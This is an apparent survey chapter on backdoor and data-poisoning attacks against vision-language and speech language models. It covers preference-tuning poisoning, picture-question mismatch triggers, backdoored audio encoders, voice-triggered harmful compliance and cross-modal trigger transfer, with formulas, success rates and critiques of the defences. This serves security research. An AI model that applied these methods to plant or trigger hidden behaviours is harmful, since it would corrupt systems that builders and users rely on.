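DPOison-VL applies clean-label poisoning to preference tuning. In one of its tasks, the attacker wants the model to call red traffic lights green. Each poisoned example has a photograph of a green light, the question "What color is the traffic light?", a preferred answer that says green and a rejected answer that says red. The preferences are correct, and the attacker changes only the image, in a way that is hard to see.

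A correct statement about a green light can affect answers about red ones because both depend on the same weights. Jian and Yang define a margin T, the average amount by which the model favours the correct answer over the attacker's answer on clean photographs of red lights. Let g_T be the gradient of this margin, the direction in which changing the weights would raise it fastest, and let g_p be the gradient of the DPO loss on the poisoned pairs. A training step of size η moves the weights against g_p, so the poison changes the margin by approximately

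$$\Delta T \approx -\eta\,\langle g_T,\, g_p\rangle$$

The attacker adjusts the pixels until the two gradients point in similar directions. Then every step that teaches the model to prefer "green" for the poisoned photograph also makes it less likely to say "red" when the light is red. The attacker calculates this alignment for a single step at the start of training, but in the experiments the effect lasted through complete runs.

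The attacker has data-only access, contributing only preference pairs, but needs the victim's starting weights to compute the gradients. That is realistic if the victim is tuning a public model. Jian and Yang combined the poison with 12,283 clean pairs, so a poison rate of 2% means about 246 pairs. The table compares attack success rates on Qwen3-VL-2B for three tasks: identifying Donald Trump as Joe Biden, calling red cars blue, and calling red lights green.

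| Training data | Identity (2% poison) | Car colour (5%) | Traffic light (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs only | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random noise in the images | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Images that imitate another concept's encoder vectors | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Swapped preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

Altering only the images worked about as well as openly reversing the preferences. The approach behind *Shadowcast*, shown in the third row, almost completely failed here. A preference pair trains the model on a comparison between two answers, so altering an image so that the encoder represents it like another concept is apparently not enough.

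The paper measures clean accuracy on pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights, for which the attacker's answer is correct. A model that called every light green would therefore score 100% on the green lights. Two general question-answering benchmarks provide a better check. In the traffic-light task, neither benchmark score fell by more than 0.7 points at any poison rate from 2% to 5%.

Jian and Yang also repeated the junk-food task from *Shadowcast*. At a 2% poison rate, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B. The method can therefore change a model's judgements as well as the names and colours it gives.

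### A mismatch between picture and question as the trigger

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor that is triggered when the image and the question disagree. The model answers normally if the question mentions a red bus and the photograph shows one. If the question calls a white curtain red, the model gives the attacker's output. Neither the picture nor the wording is suspicious alone, so a search for strange patches or words would find nothing.

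The attacker has access only to the training data and doesn't know which model the victim will train. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 5,000 clean examples plus 250 poisoned ones. Mismatches made by rewording the question succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, and those made by editing the image 91% to 99%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by at most 1.5 points. In tests with reworded questions about objects, 50 poisoned examples were enough for success rates of 89% to 96%.

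The models seem to have learned the mismatch itself, because those poisoned with edited images still gave the attacker's output more than 98.7% of the time when questions were reworded. They rarely gave it when a question about an object matched its picture (1.1% of the time at most). The attack was less reliable on colour questions. In the worst case, LLaVA gave the attacker's output for 6.8% of colour questions that matched their pictures.

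Unusually, users can activate this kind of backdoor by accident. Zhong and colleagues mention children who call every tablet an iPad and colour-blind users who misname a colour. Accidental activation endangers users, but it might also expose the backdoor, since people often ask about things that aren't in a picture.

Their comparison with simpler triggers helps show what each part of the model contributes. A special word in the question worked every time, but a small mark in a fixed corner of the image worked at most 2.7% of the time. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the encoder produces almost the same vectors with or without the mark. If the encoder is frozen, the connector and the language model can learn to react to differences in its vectors, but they can't recover a difference that the encoder has discarded. (An attacker who publishes a connector can also put the backdoor there in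 advance.) However, VLOOD's trigger, which is also a small pattern, worked almost every time when half of the training examples were poisoned. The poison rate or the training method may explain the different results, but these experiments don't separate their effects.

### Choosing the target after training

In most backdoors, the attacker fixes the output before training begins. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "programmable" backdoor that lets the attacker choose the output after training. Each poisoned example is a photograph with a small, unrelated picture pasted into it, and its caption describes the small picture instead of the main scene. Because the pasted pictures vary, the model can't memorise one response and instead learns to describe whatever appears in the area where they are pasted.

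After training, the attacker chooses any caption and finds or generates a picture to match it. Pasting that picture into the input image would be obvious, and even an unpoisoned model described the pasted picture 43.3% of the time. The attacker therefore searches for a faint change to the image, or an abstract-looking patch, that makes an encoder produce vectors similar to those for the pasted picture. These disguised triggers affected an unpoisoned model at most 2.0% of the time.

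Lin and colleagues tested targets that were not used in the poisoning. The stronger of two faint disturbances succeeded 86.0% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 and between 78% and 82% of the time on Qwen3-VL and MiniGPT-v2. Two earlier attacks, extended to several targets, succeeded at least 97% of the time on the targets used in training but never on a new one. In a more realistic trial with 200 arbitrary captions and machine-generated pictures, the faint disturbance succeeded 83.7% of the time. Poisoned LLaVA models scored 60.1% to 60.5% on one general benchmark, compared with 60.2% for a clean model. On a second benchmark, they scored slightly higher in perception and slightly lower in reasoning than the clean model.

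The attacker has data-only access, contributing image–caption pairs without changing the victim's training procedure. Making the disguised triggers also requires a public encoder, but not the victim's weights. The attack's weak point is the training data, because only the triggers used after training are disguised. The poisoned examples are dirty-label, with visible pasted pictures and captions that don't describe the main scene, so a person who looked at them would probably be suspicious.

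### Comparing the success rates

The researchers define success differently, so these attacks shouldn't be ranked by their percentages. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target word appears anywhere in the answer. Zhong and colleagues try several mismatches on many of their examples and, in their main results, count a success if any of them works. Lin and colleagues measure the output's similarity to the chosen caption and accept anything above a threshold, so a caption with some wrong details can pass. Jian and Yang use an OpenAI model, GPT-6-luna, to judge whether an answer makes the attacker's claim about the main subject. They also read the answers themselves and got success rates within 2.5 points of the model's.

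These four papers fine-tuned open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the models had between 1 and 11 billion parameters, and none of the papers attacked a deployed commercial model. VLOOD requires the victim model's weights, so it could not be used on a model available only through an online service.

The closest evidence about models with private weights comes from attacks prepared without the victim's weights. When Jian and Yang reused DPOison-VL images made for Qwen3-VL-2B to poison three other models, the traffic-light attack succeeded 41% to 59% of the time and the car-colour attack only 15% to 19%. The identity attack succeeded 13% to 21% of the time, but the InternVL models often refuse to identify people, so that figure is hard to interpret. CBV's success rate fell much less, reaching 84% to 88% on captions for all four of its victims using only CLIP to prepare the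 attack. Keeping weights private would therefore give a company some protection against DPOison-VL, but would probably do little to stop an attack like CBV if the company trained on the poisoned dataset.

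## Which part of a speech language model carries a backdoor

A speech language model answers questions about a recording, such as what the speaker said or how they sounded. It usually has the same layout as a vision-language model, with an encoder, a connector and a language model. Builders often take the encoder and the language model from other organisations, so it matters which part carries a backdoor and whether the backdoor survives when that part is reused in a new system.

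Sound differs from images in several ways that affect an attack. A recording is a signal spread over time, and an attacker usually adds the trigger on top of the speech instead of replacing part of it. If x(t) is the speech and g(t) is the trigger sound, the model receives

$$\tilde{x}(t) = x(t) + g(t-s)$$

where s is the moment when the trigger starts. An attacker who plays a sound in a room can't choose s precisely, so the trigger has to work wherever it falls. The encoder produces a vector for each short stretch of sound, and a brief noise mainly affects the vectors near it. This is a bigger problem for an attacker who wants to change a whole transcript than for one who wants to change a single judgement about the speaker.

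Ordinary background noise can also be a trigger. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, poisoned small classifiers that recognise ten spoken keywords, using rain, a whistle and birdsong as triggers. With access only to the training data and a 5% poison rate, the attacks succeeded between 96% and nearly 100% of the time. The method also worked when they recorded people speaking with real cicadas in the background. The weather or an insect can activate such a backdoor without anyone playing the trigger, which makes the attack easier to carry out, but accidental activations might also expose it. An ultrasonic trigger mostly failed on the same keywords because the recordings' sampling rate was too low to capture it.

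A speech recording contains both words and clues to the speaker's emotion, age and gender. A speech language model may infer all of these from the same vectors, so an attacker who corrupts one task has to avoid damaging the others.

### One click and four tasks

In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a speech language model whose parts they could train or freeze separately. The encoder was WavLM Large, and they trained 15 of its 24 layers. The connector was a small convolutional network. The language model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They froze its weights and trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on the task.

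The trigger was a short typewriter click at a random point in the recording. The attack was dirty-label poisoning with data-only access, in which the attacker added the click to some training recordings and changed their labels. Fortier and colleagues attacked each task in a separate training run.

| Task | Poison rate | Attacker's output | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 5% | One fixed sentence | 99.2% |
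| Emotion | 7.5% | "Angry" | 93.7% |
| Gender | 7.5% | "Female" | 94.4% |
| Age | 7.5% | 25 | 94.2% |

Ordinary performance stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the correct transcript, was 2.1% with the poison and 2.5% without it. Emotion accuracy was 64.2% with the poison and 61.2% without it. The attack also worked with three other encoders, although its success rate on the age task fell to 51.8% with wav2vec 2.0.

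A single click was enough to attack emotion, gender and age recognition, but Fortier and colleagues had to repeat it throughout the recording to replace a whole transcript. According to them, a transcript depends on every part of the recording, and one click can't affect distant parts. Repeating the click in the emotion task lowered the attack success rate by about 10%, perhaps because the model treated the repeated clicks as noise.

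### Poisoning one part at a time

To find out what each part contributes, Fortier and colleagues repeated the transcription and emotion attacks with only some parts trained on poisoned data. In the first six variations below, they froze one or two parts with weights from a clean model and trained the rest on poisoned data. In the last three, they froze one part from the fully poisoned model and trained the other two on clean data. The table gives attack success rates.

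| Setup | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pipeline poisoned | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Everything except the encoder | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Everything except the connector | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Everything except the language model | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Encoder alone | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector alone | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model alone | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Poisoned encoder reused, rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 63.5% |
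| Poisoned connector reused, rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Poisoned language model reused, rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 17.2% |

The encoder is the strongest carrier, and the only part that could sustain both backdoors almost fully by itself. But the attack doesn't need a poisoned encoder, since the connector and the language model together still learned both backdoors 91.0% of the time when the encoder was clean and frozen. So the clean encoder's vectors must retain some trace of the click. In Zhong and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, a small mark in the corner almost never worked, possibly because the encoder had discarded it.

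The language model was the weakest carrier. Fortier and colleagues suggest that it has little opportunity to encode a new signal because its job is to turn existing information about the speech into text. Training only the adapters may also have contributed, and the language model might carry a backdoor more effectively if all its weights were trained.

In the emotion test, the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time with a clean, frozen connector, but ordinary emotion accuracy fell to 46.4%, which a builder would probably notice. Fortier and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model labels recordings containing the click "angry". Random guessing among six emotions would produce that label about 17% of the time, so the results for the reused connector and language model may just be ordinary mistakes. The reused encoder's 63.5% is too high to explain that way.

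The reused encoder is also the most worrying case in practice, because it matches what happens when someone releases an encoder for others to build on. A builder who trained everything else on clean data would still get a partly working emotion backdoor.

### Why clean retraining erased one backdoor and not the other

Fortier and colleagues traced the reused encoder's effect by comparing 100 recordings per dataset with copies that contained the click. In an unpoisoned model, the two versions had almost identical vectors. In the poisoned encoder, their cosine similarity fell to 0.62 for the transcription attack and to between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other three. After the vectors passed through a connector trained on clean data, those for transcription, gender and age were almost identical again, but the similarity for emotion rose only to 0.93. The attack success rates fit this pattern, since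 reusing the encoder also failed for gender and age.

They hypothesize that clean training erases a backdoor when the attacker's output plainly contradicts the correct answer. The fixed sentence is clearly the wrong transcript, and "female" is clearly the wrong label for a man's voice. Emotion is more ambiguous. The same recording could plausibly sound fearful or angry, so clean training may leave the link between the click and "angry" partly in place. They add that a transcription backdoor has to override every part of the recording, so it might either work completely or not at all.

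The hypothesis fits all four results, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The emotion dataset, in which 91 actors repeated the same 12 sentences, was by far the smallest of the three, so the new connector had much less clean data to learn from. Transcription also had a stricter test, because only the exact sentence counted as a success. Comparing clear and ambiguous emotions within a single dataset would test the hypothesis better.

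### Clusters that follow gender

Fortier and colleagues also tested latent separability by applying activation clustering to the encoder's output, which split each target class into two groups. Transcription and age have no fixed classes, so the researchers constructed substitute classes. For transcription, they mixed 500 poisoned recordings with 10,000 clean ones, and for age they used everyone between 18 and 32.

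In all four tasks, the two-way split failed to isolate the poisoned examples. In the transcription, emotion and age attacks, the recordings grouped mainly by the speaker's gender. One of the two age clusters, for example, was 98% male and only 35% poisoned. In the gender attack, the poisoned examples were men labelled as women, so a split by gender would have found them, but the clusters didn't follow gender.

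The variance formula from the discussion of spectral methods helps explain the transcription result. Poison that makes up 4.8% of the sample adds about 0.045d² to the variance, where d is the distance between the group averages, while an equal mix of men and women adds 0.25d². At equal distances, gender adds more than five times as much, so a two-way split will tend to separate the sample by gender. Rarity can't explain the emotion result, because roughly a quarter of the recordings labelled "angry" contained the click, assuming the six emotions were equally common. The encoder apparently gave other features of the speech more weight.

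With four clusters, the poisoned examples ended up in a single cluster for every task, so they are separable to some extent, but they aren't the most prominent group. Fortier and colleagues found the number four by trial and error, using their knowledge of which examples they had poisoned. A defender wouldn't know how many clusters to use or which one to delete. In the emotion task, one of the four clusters consisted mostly (84%) of actors saying "It's eleven o'clock", and a defender could easily mistake such a cluster for the poison.

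### Encoders made to fail on command

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that builders can rely on clean training, even though most reused parts failed to carry the backdoor. Acoustic foundation models are general-purpose speech encoders that developers adapt to particular tasks. In this component release, an attacker downloads such a model, retrains it to contain a backdoor and republishes it. The attacker doesn't need the original training data or any knowledge of the later task.

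The attacker trains the encoder with a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\, D(\hat{o}, v) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

Here ô is the encoder's internal representation of a recording with the trigger, v is a fixed vector, D measures the distance between ô and v, and κ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes every triggered recording towards the same vector, whatever the speaker says. The second keeps the encoder useful for ordinary recordings.

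Yun and colleagues tested nine tasks, mostly with a siren as the trigger. The table shows results for five of them with the HuBERT encoder. The first row gives word error rates, where lower is better, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Task | Clean encoder, siren | Backdoored encoder, no siren | Backdoored encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (errors) | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Keyword recognition | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
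| Speaker identification | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Intent classification | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Emotion recognition | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |

Unlike Fortier and colleagues' attack, this one makes the system fail without controlling what it outputs. That probably helps the attack survive later training. If the encoder replaces the speech with an almost constant vector, the later components can't recover the missing words. To produce a sentence chosen by the attacker, those components would have to map the encoder's signal to that sentence.

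The siren also worked through the air. When Yun and colleagues played speech from one loudspeaker and a one-second siren from another, the backdoored encoder's word error rate was 82.7%, compared with 24.8% for a clean encoder under the same conditions. Since one second of sound ruined most of the transcript, the limited effect of a single click probably doesn't apply to audio triggers in general. An attacker who controls the encoder's training can teach it to react more strongly to a trigger than it would from poisoned labels alone.

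An audio trigger can also depend on the order of sounds. In another test, the attacker trained the encoder to fail when a beep preceded a dog's bark. That sequence produced a word error rate of 81.9%, but either sound alone, or both in reverse order, kept the rate below 15%. Such a backdoor is much less likely to activate by accident, and a defender who tests individual sounds would miss it.

Standard retraining on 10 hours of labelled speech left the original backdoor in place. Retraining on at least 80 hours, for about 13 times as long, weakened it and brought the word error rate on triggered recordings below 20%, but few developers outside transcription have that much labelled speech. Because the amount of clean training matters, it is harder to conclude that Fortier and colleagues' emotion backdoor survived only because the labels were ambiguous. Yun and colleagues also tried to prune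 the backdoor by removing 60% of the neurons, but the word error rate was still 37.3% with the siren and doubled to 23.4% on ordinary speech.

Their systems put small task-specific models on top of the encoder. They didn't test a speech language model, but WavLM, the encoder family Fortier and colleagues used, was also vulnerable.

### When the voice is the trigger

An attacker can use a change in the speech itself as the trigger, instead of an added noise. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three audio language models so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they should refuse. They assumed an attacker who knows the model and can change some of the training data but doesn't control the training settings. Changes in emotion or speaking rate succeeded more than 95% of the time at a poison rate as low as 3%, while background noise averaged about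 90%. Changes in volume barely worked, perhaps because recordings vary so much in loudness that models learn to ignore it.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used one person's natural voice as the trigger. An attacker with training access first fine-tunes the model to distinguish speakers, then trains it to produce a chosen output for the target's voice. About two minutes of real recordings were enough when supplemented with cloned speech. On new recordings of the target, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time on Whisper-medium and 97.0% on Parakeet, both transcription models. The rates were 77.4% and 92.4% on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model.

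The audio language models were also much less selective. On one benchmark of ordinary speech, the larger Qwen model gave the attacker's output for 19.5% of recordings and the smaller one for 26.1%. A builder who tested the models on that benchmark would quickly notice. Relabelling the target's recordings without the first stage also taught a fixed output, but it made the backdoor less selective. An attacker with access only to the data might therefore manage a cruder version of the attack.

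Krčo and colleagues note that filtering out non-speech sounds blocked an earlier attack on Whisper. Such a filter has nothing to remove in their attack, where the trigger is the speaker's own voice. Fine-tuning on clean data removed their backdoor. Disguising the speaker's voice weakened it, but an attacker who prepared for that defence could get around it.

### Attacking and defending speech classifiers

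Most speech defences, and many of the attacks, come from work on classifiers. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, mixed a snippet of synthetic speech into real recordings and relabelled them "angry". The attacker has access only to the data. Averaged over four encoders, the attack success rate ranged from 53.1% on one dataset to 96.3% on another.

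Huang and colleagues got these results by poisoning 60% of the training recordings, though they describe their poison rates as low. An outside contributor could hardly poison that large a share. Their formula also inflates the success rate by counting test recordings that were already angry. The study shows that emotion classifiers can learn a synthetic-speech trigger, but it is weak evidence that an outsider could plant one.

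Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, present a defence for keyword classifiers that they first published at a 2024 conference. It checks recordings while the model is in use. The defender mixes each recording with N other sounds and measures how uncertain the classifier's predictions become:

$$H = \frac{H_1 + \dots + H_N}{N}, \qquad H_n = -\sum_{k} p_n(k)\,\log_2 p_n(k)$$

Here p_n(k) is the probability the classifier assigns to keyword k for the n-th mixture, and H_n is the classifier's uncertainty about that mixture. Mixing in other sounds normally makes the classifier less certain. If a trigger is present, the classifier tends to keep predicting the attacker's keyword, so a low H suggests a trigger. A second network then tries to remove the trigger by masking parts of the spectrogram.

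When the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean recordings, it missed at most 10% of triggered ones. Cleaning reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10% in every test. The classifier then correctly recognised the keyword in 86% to 95% of cleaned recordings when the trigger was an environmental sound or a high-pitched tone, but in as few as 61% when it was random noise, which overlaps more with speech. Cleaning also lowered accuracy on recordings that had no trigger, by up to 36 percentage points when the network had learned to remove random noise.

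Both stages would be hard to apply to a speech language model. The detector needs probabilities over a fixed list of keywords, which a model that answers in free text doesn't have. The cleaning stage works best when the trigger and the speech occupy different frequencies, and they don't when the speaker's own voice is the trigger.

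## How a backdoor can pass from one modality to another

Most of the attacks described so far plant and activate a backdoor through the same kind of input. For example, a model that learned to react to a click does so only when the click is in its audio input. However, if a model maps images, sounds and text into a shared space, a picture might also trigger a behaviour the model learned from text, and a defender who checked only the text would miss this.

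A backdoor could pass from one modality to another in two ways. In spontaneous transfer, an ordinary input activates the backdoor because its meaning resembles the trigger's. A model poisoned to react to the word "umbrella" would also react to a photograph of an umbrella. In computed transfer, the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate changes to an image or a recording until its vectors resemble the trigger's, whatever its content. Spontaneous transfer would be more worrying, because an attacker with data-only access could exploit it without knowing anything about the model. The two cross-modal attacks below rely on computed transfer.

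### The shared space and the modality gap

A backdoor in a language model reacts to the vectors the model receives, whatever input produced them. If an image produced exactly the same vector as a trigger word, the model would have little basis for distinguishing the two.

An image and a text with the same meaning seldom produce the same vector. Each modality tends to occupy its own region of the space, a partial separation called the modality gap. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a distance of 0.82 between CLIP's image and text vectors, as measured in *Mind the Gap* (2022). CLIP's vectors have length 1, so two at right angles would be 1.41 apart.

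The contrastive loss allows such a gap because it only requires a picture to be more similar to its own caption than to other captions. If every image–caption similarity fell by the same amount, each caption's share of the score would stay the same, and so would the loss.

In the invented example below, the first coordinate mainly reflects whether the input is text or an image, and the second reflects its subject. All the vectors have length 1. Suppose the backdoor activates when an input's cosine similarity to the word "umbrella" is at least 0.9.

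| Input | Vector | Similarity to "umbrella" | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "umbrella" | (0.96, 0.28) | 1.00 | Active |
| The word "bus" | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.84 | Inactive |
| Photo of an umbrella | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.54 | Inactive |
| Photo of a bus | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.00 | Inactive |
| Bus photo after computed changes | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.94 | Active |

The word "umbrella" is closer to the umbrella photo than to the bus photo, so the embedding space still matches pictures with words correctly. But the word is even closer to the unrelated word "bus", because both are text. This gap between text and images keeps the umbrella photo from activating the backdoor. Without the gap, the photo and the word "umbrella" would have the same vector, and the backdoor would transfer to images on its own.

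The last row shows computed transfer. An attacker with the weights can work out how each pixel affects the similarity, adjust the pixels slightly and repeat. If x is the original image, E the encoder, C the connector and v the vector to imitate, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(C(E(x+\delta)),\,v\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

where ε limits the size of the change. The altered photo can still look like a bus to a person. Real models have no single threshold and use far more dimensions, but the attacks below follow the same logic.

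### Poisoning only the connector

Wang and colleagues study an attacker who trains a poisoned connector for a particular public encoder and language model, then publishes it. The victim gets the encoder and language model from their official sources and leaves them frozen. The attacker must compute every input that activates the backdoor, using local copies of the encoder and the poisoned connector.

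The attacker takes one seed example and makes 49 altered versions of it, such as cropped or blurred copies. All 50 come from a single modality, and the attacker pairs them with a fixed sentence, which was harmless in these tests. The attacker then adds 450 clean examples, for a poison rate of 10%. Two extra terms in the loss keep the connector close to the original. One limits changes to its weights, and the other limits changes to its output on clean examples. After training, the poisoned examples produce similar vectors. The attacker averages these vectors and steers inputs from other modalities towards that average.

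The main test system was PandaGPT, which uses the ImageBind encoder to place six modalities in one space. NExT-GPT has a similar layout, but its developers fine-tuned the language model differently. ChatBridge has a more complex connector, which selects information using a separate set of learned query vectors for each modality. Text bypasses that connector, so only images and sound are relevant there.

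The table shows the share of altered inputs that produced the complete target sentence at the best setting within the limits on δ. The last column is a control in which the researchers computed inputs for PandaGPT with a clean connector.

| Poisoned with | Activated through | PandaGPT | NExT-GPT | ChatBridge | PandaGPT, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Sound | 99.2% | 99.4% | 61.0% | 98.5% |
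| Images | Text | 99.4% | 99.8% | – | 99.2% |
| Sound | Images | 74.5% | 96.0% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| Sound | Text | 98.5% | 99.9% | – | 99.2% |
| Text | Images | 92.5% | 99.0% | – | 81.5% |
| Text | Sound | 95.0% | 99.8% | – | 98.5% |

Ten of the 14 cross-modal tests on poisoned systems reached 95% or more. On PandaGPT, no unaltered input produced the target sentence, and the quality of ordinary captions barely changed. However, the researchers checked unaltered inputs only in the modality they had used for poisoning, so they did not test whether, for example, ordinary recordings activated a backdoor planted through images.

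Wang and colleagues altered the input file itself only for images. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so for text they altered the encoder's vectors, and the altered vectors don't correspond to anything a user could type. They call this a diagnostic. For sound, they altered features of the recording, which an attacker would still have to turn back into audio.

The modality gap is visible in their measurements. On PandaGPT, unaltered inputs from another modality had average similarities of 0.19 to 0.47 to the target vector, and the computed changes raised these to at least 0.95. Images aimed at a backdoor planted through sound had the lowest starting similarity and were also the least successful combination on PandaGPT. Their success rate was 1.5% when the attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range, 18.0% at 6% and 74.5% at 13%.

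### How much the poisoned connector adds

Attackers can also compute adversarial inputs, which make an unpoisoned model produce a chosen sentence. These worked very well on PandaGPT's clean connector. Poisoning the connector with images raised success by only 0.7 percentage points through sound and 0.2 points through text. Of PandaGPT's six cross-modal combinations, three did better than the clean control and three did worse. The only large gain was 11 points, for a backdoor planted through text and activated through images. A backdoor both planted and activated through images gained 18 points (from 81.5% to 99.5%), but it did not cross modalities.

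Poisoning adds so little partly because the attacker never changes the language model. Any vector that makes the model write the target sentence in the poisoned system would have the same effect in a clean system given the same prompt. Poisoning the connector identifies such a vector and may make it easier to reach. The paper's control optimises inputs directly for the target sentence, but a more precise control would steer them towards that same vector through the clean connector.

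Wang and colleagues argue that their attacker has a practical advantage because they can prepare inputs offline, while a direct attack needs repeated feedback from the victim's system. That advantage seems small in their scenario because the encoder and language model are public, so an attacker who also had the clean connector could run the direct attack on a local copy. Poisoning does reduce the computation needed for each input, since the calculation can skip the language model.

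The control also makes the repair results harder to interpret. Retraining the poisoned connector for 20 passes over clean images lowered the attack's success rate through images from 99.5% to 81.0%, but the rates through sound and text stayed above 99%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survives, but adversarial inputs achieved similar rates on a connector that never had a backdoor (81.5%, 98.5% and 99.2%). The two sets of inputs came from different calculations, so the match may be a coincidence, but high success after retraining isn't good evidence that the backdoor remains.

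Defences that process the input disrupt the computed changes but don't repair the connector. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate through images to zero, but the rate returned to between 82.5% and 93.0% when the attacker allowed for the compression in advance.

### Reaching a text backdoor through an image

The second attack, from a separate group, starts with a vision-language model that already has a text backdoor, planted by any means. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the attack "backdoor infection" in *Under the Skin*. The attacker knows the model's weights and the original trigger but can't change the weights. They compute an image that activates the backdoor when the text contains no trigger. The idea could apply in other directions, but the experiments only test transfer from text to images.

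Wang and colleagues base the attack on the fact that many vision-language models put image and text vectors into one sequence and process them all with the same self-attention weights. They hypothesize that a trigger word's vector will activate the backdoor wherever it appears in that sequence, including among the image vectors. They then prove that an image can be as effective a trigger as the word, but the proof assumes that the encoder and connector are invertible, so that some image produces exactly the required vector. Real encoders are not guaranteed to be invertible, so experiments still need to test whether the language model reacts to a trigger vector among the image vectors and whether an attacker can find an image that produces one.

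For the first test, they fine-tuned 13 models on text alone to plant 16 combinations of trigger and behaviour, such as refusing to answer or insulting the user. They then wrote the trigger's vectors directly into some positions that normally hold image vectors. The resulting sequence doesn't have to be one that a real image could produce.

The table shows results for two triggers that make a model refuse. The tests used ordinary photographs and a request to describe them, with trigger vectors replacing 10% of the image vectors. Both triggers worked at least 99% of the time on all these models when used as text. The last row shows an additional model with a different design.

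| Model | Trigger A: none | Trigger A: in image vectors | Trigger B: none | Trigger B: in image vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| InternVL-3-14B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first trigger supports the hypothesis on four of these models. The second shows that a trigger can work perfectly as text and still fail when its vectors appear on the image side, so a vector's effect depends on more than its content. InternVL-3-14B refused every request even without a trigger. Its text-only training had apparently taught it to refuse whenever it received this kind of photograph and request, so its refusals are not evidence of transfer. Wang and colleagues excluded 26 of the 208 model-backdoor combinations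 from this part of their analysis because the model always gave the attacker's output or gave empty or non-English answers.

Llama-3.2 uses cross-attention, which keeps image vectors out of the text sequence. Replacing up to 90% of its image vectors did not activate any of the eight refusal and insult backdoors tested. At least three of its text triggers worked every time on the same photographs, so the backdoors were present. Cross-attention may block this route, although the evidence comes from one model. Wang and colleagues note that attackers might adapt by targeting the attention layers.

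To summarise results like these, they use a score called relative improvement. When the attack raises the success rate, the score is

$$\text{relative improvement}=\frac{A_{\text{image}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{text}}-A_{\text{none}}}$$

Here A is the attack success rate with the trigger on the image side, with no trigger, or with the trigger in the text. A score of 1 means the trigger works as well on the image side as in the text. The score becomes very large when the text trigger is weak. The paper's most striking claim, an improvement of up to 330% on Gemma-3-4B, appears to come from a backdoor whose text trigger worked only 18.5% of the time on photographs. Trigger vectors on the image side raised the success rate to as much as 80.0%.

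In the second test, Wang and colleagues used real photographs. For each of eight combinations of model and backdoor, they tried to alter 100 photographs so that each one activated the backdoor. They compared their method, which imitates the trigger's vector, with a general search that works backwards from the desired output through the whole model. The table shows how many photographs each search succeeded on within the 500-step limit.

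| Model and behaviour | Imitating the trigger's vector | General search |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, refusal | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL-3-2B, refusal | 83 | 24 |
| InternVL-3-1B, insult | 48 | 71 |
| InternVL-3-8B, refusal | 4 | None found |
| Gemma-3-4B, refusal | 4 | None found |
| Gemma-3-4B, insult | None found | None found |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, insult | None found | None found |
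| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, insult | None found | None found |

These results are much weaker than those from inserting the vectors directly. On Gemma-3-4B, the inserted vectors activated both of the listed backdoors every time, but the search found a working image for only four photographs with one backdoor and none with the other. The language model reacts to the trigger's vector, but images that produce it can be hard to find. The modality gap is a likely reason, though more search steps or larger changes to the photographs might have helped.

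When the method works, it can require much less computation than the general search. On LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, each step took about one-twentieth as much, because the calculation covers only the encoder and connector.

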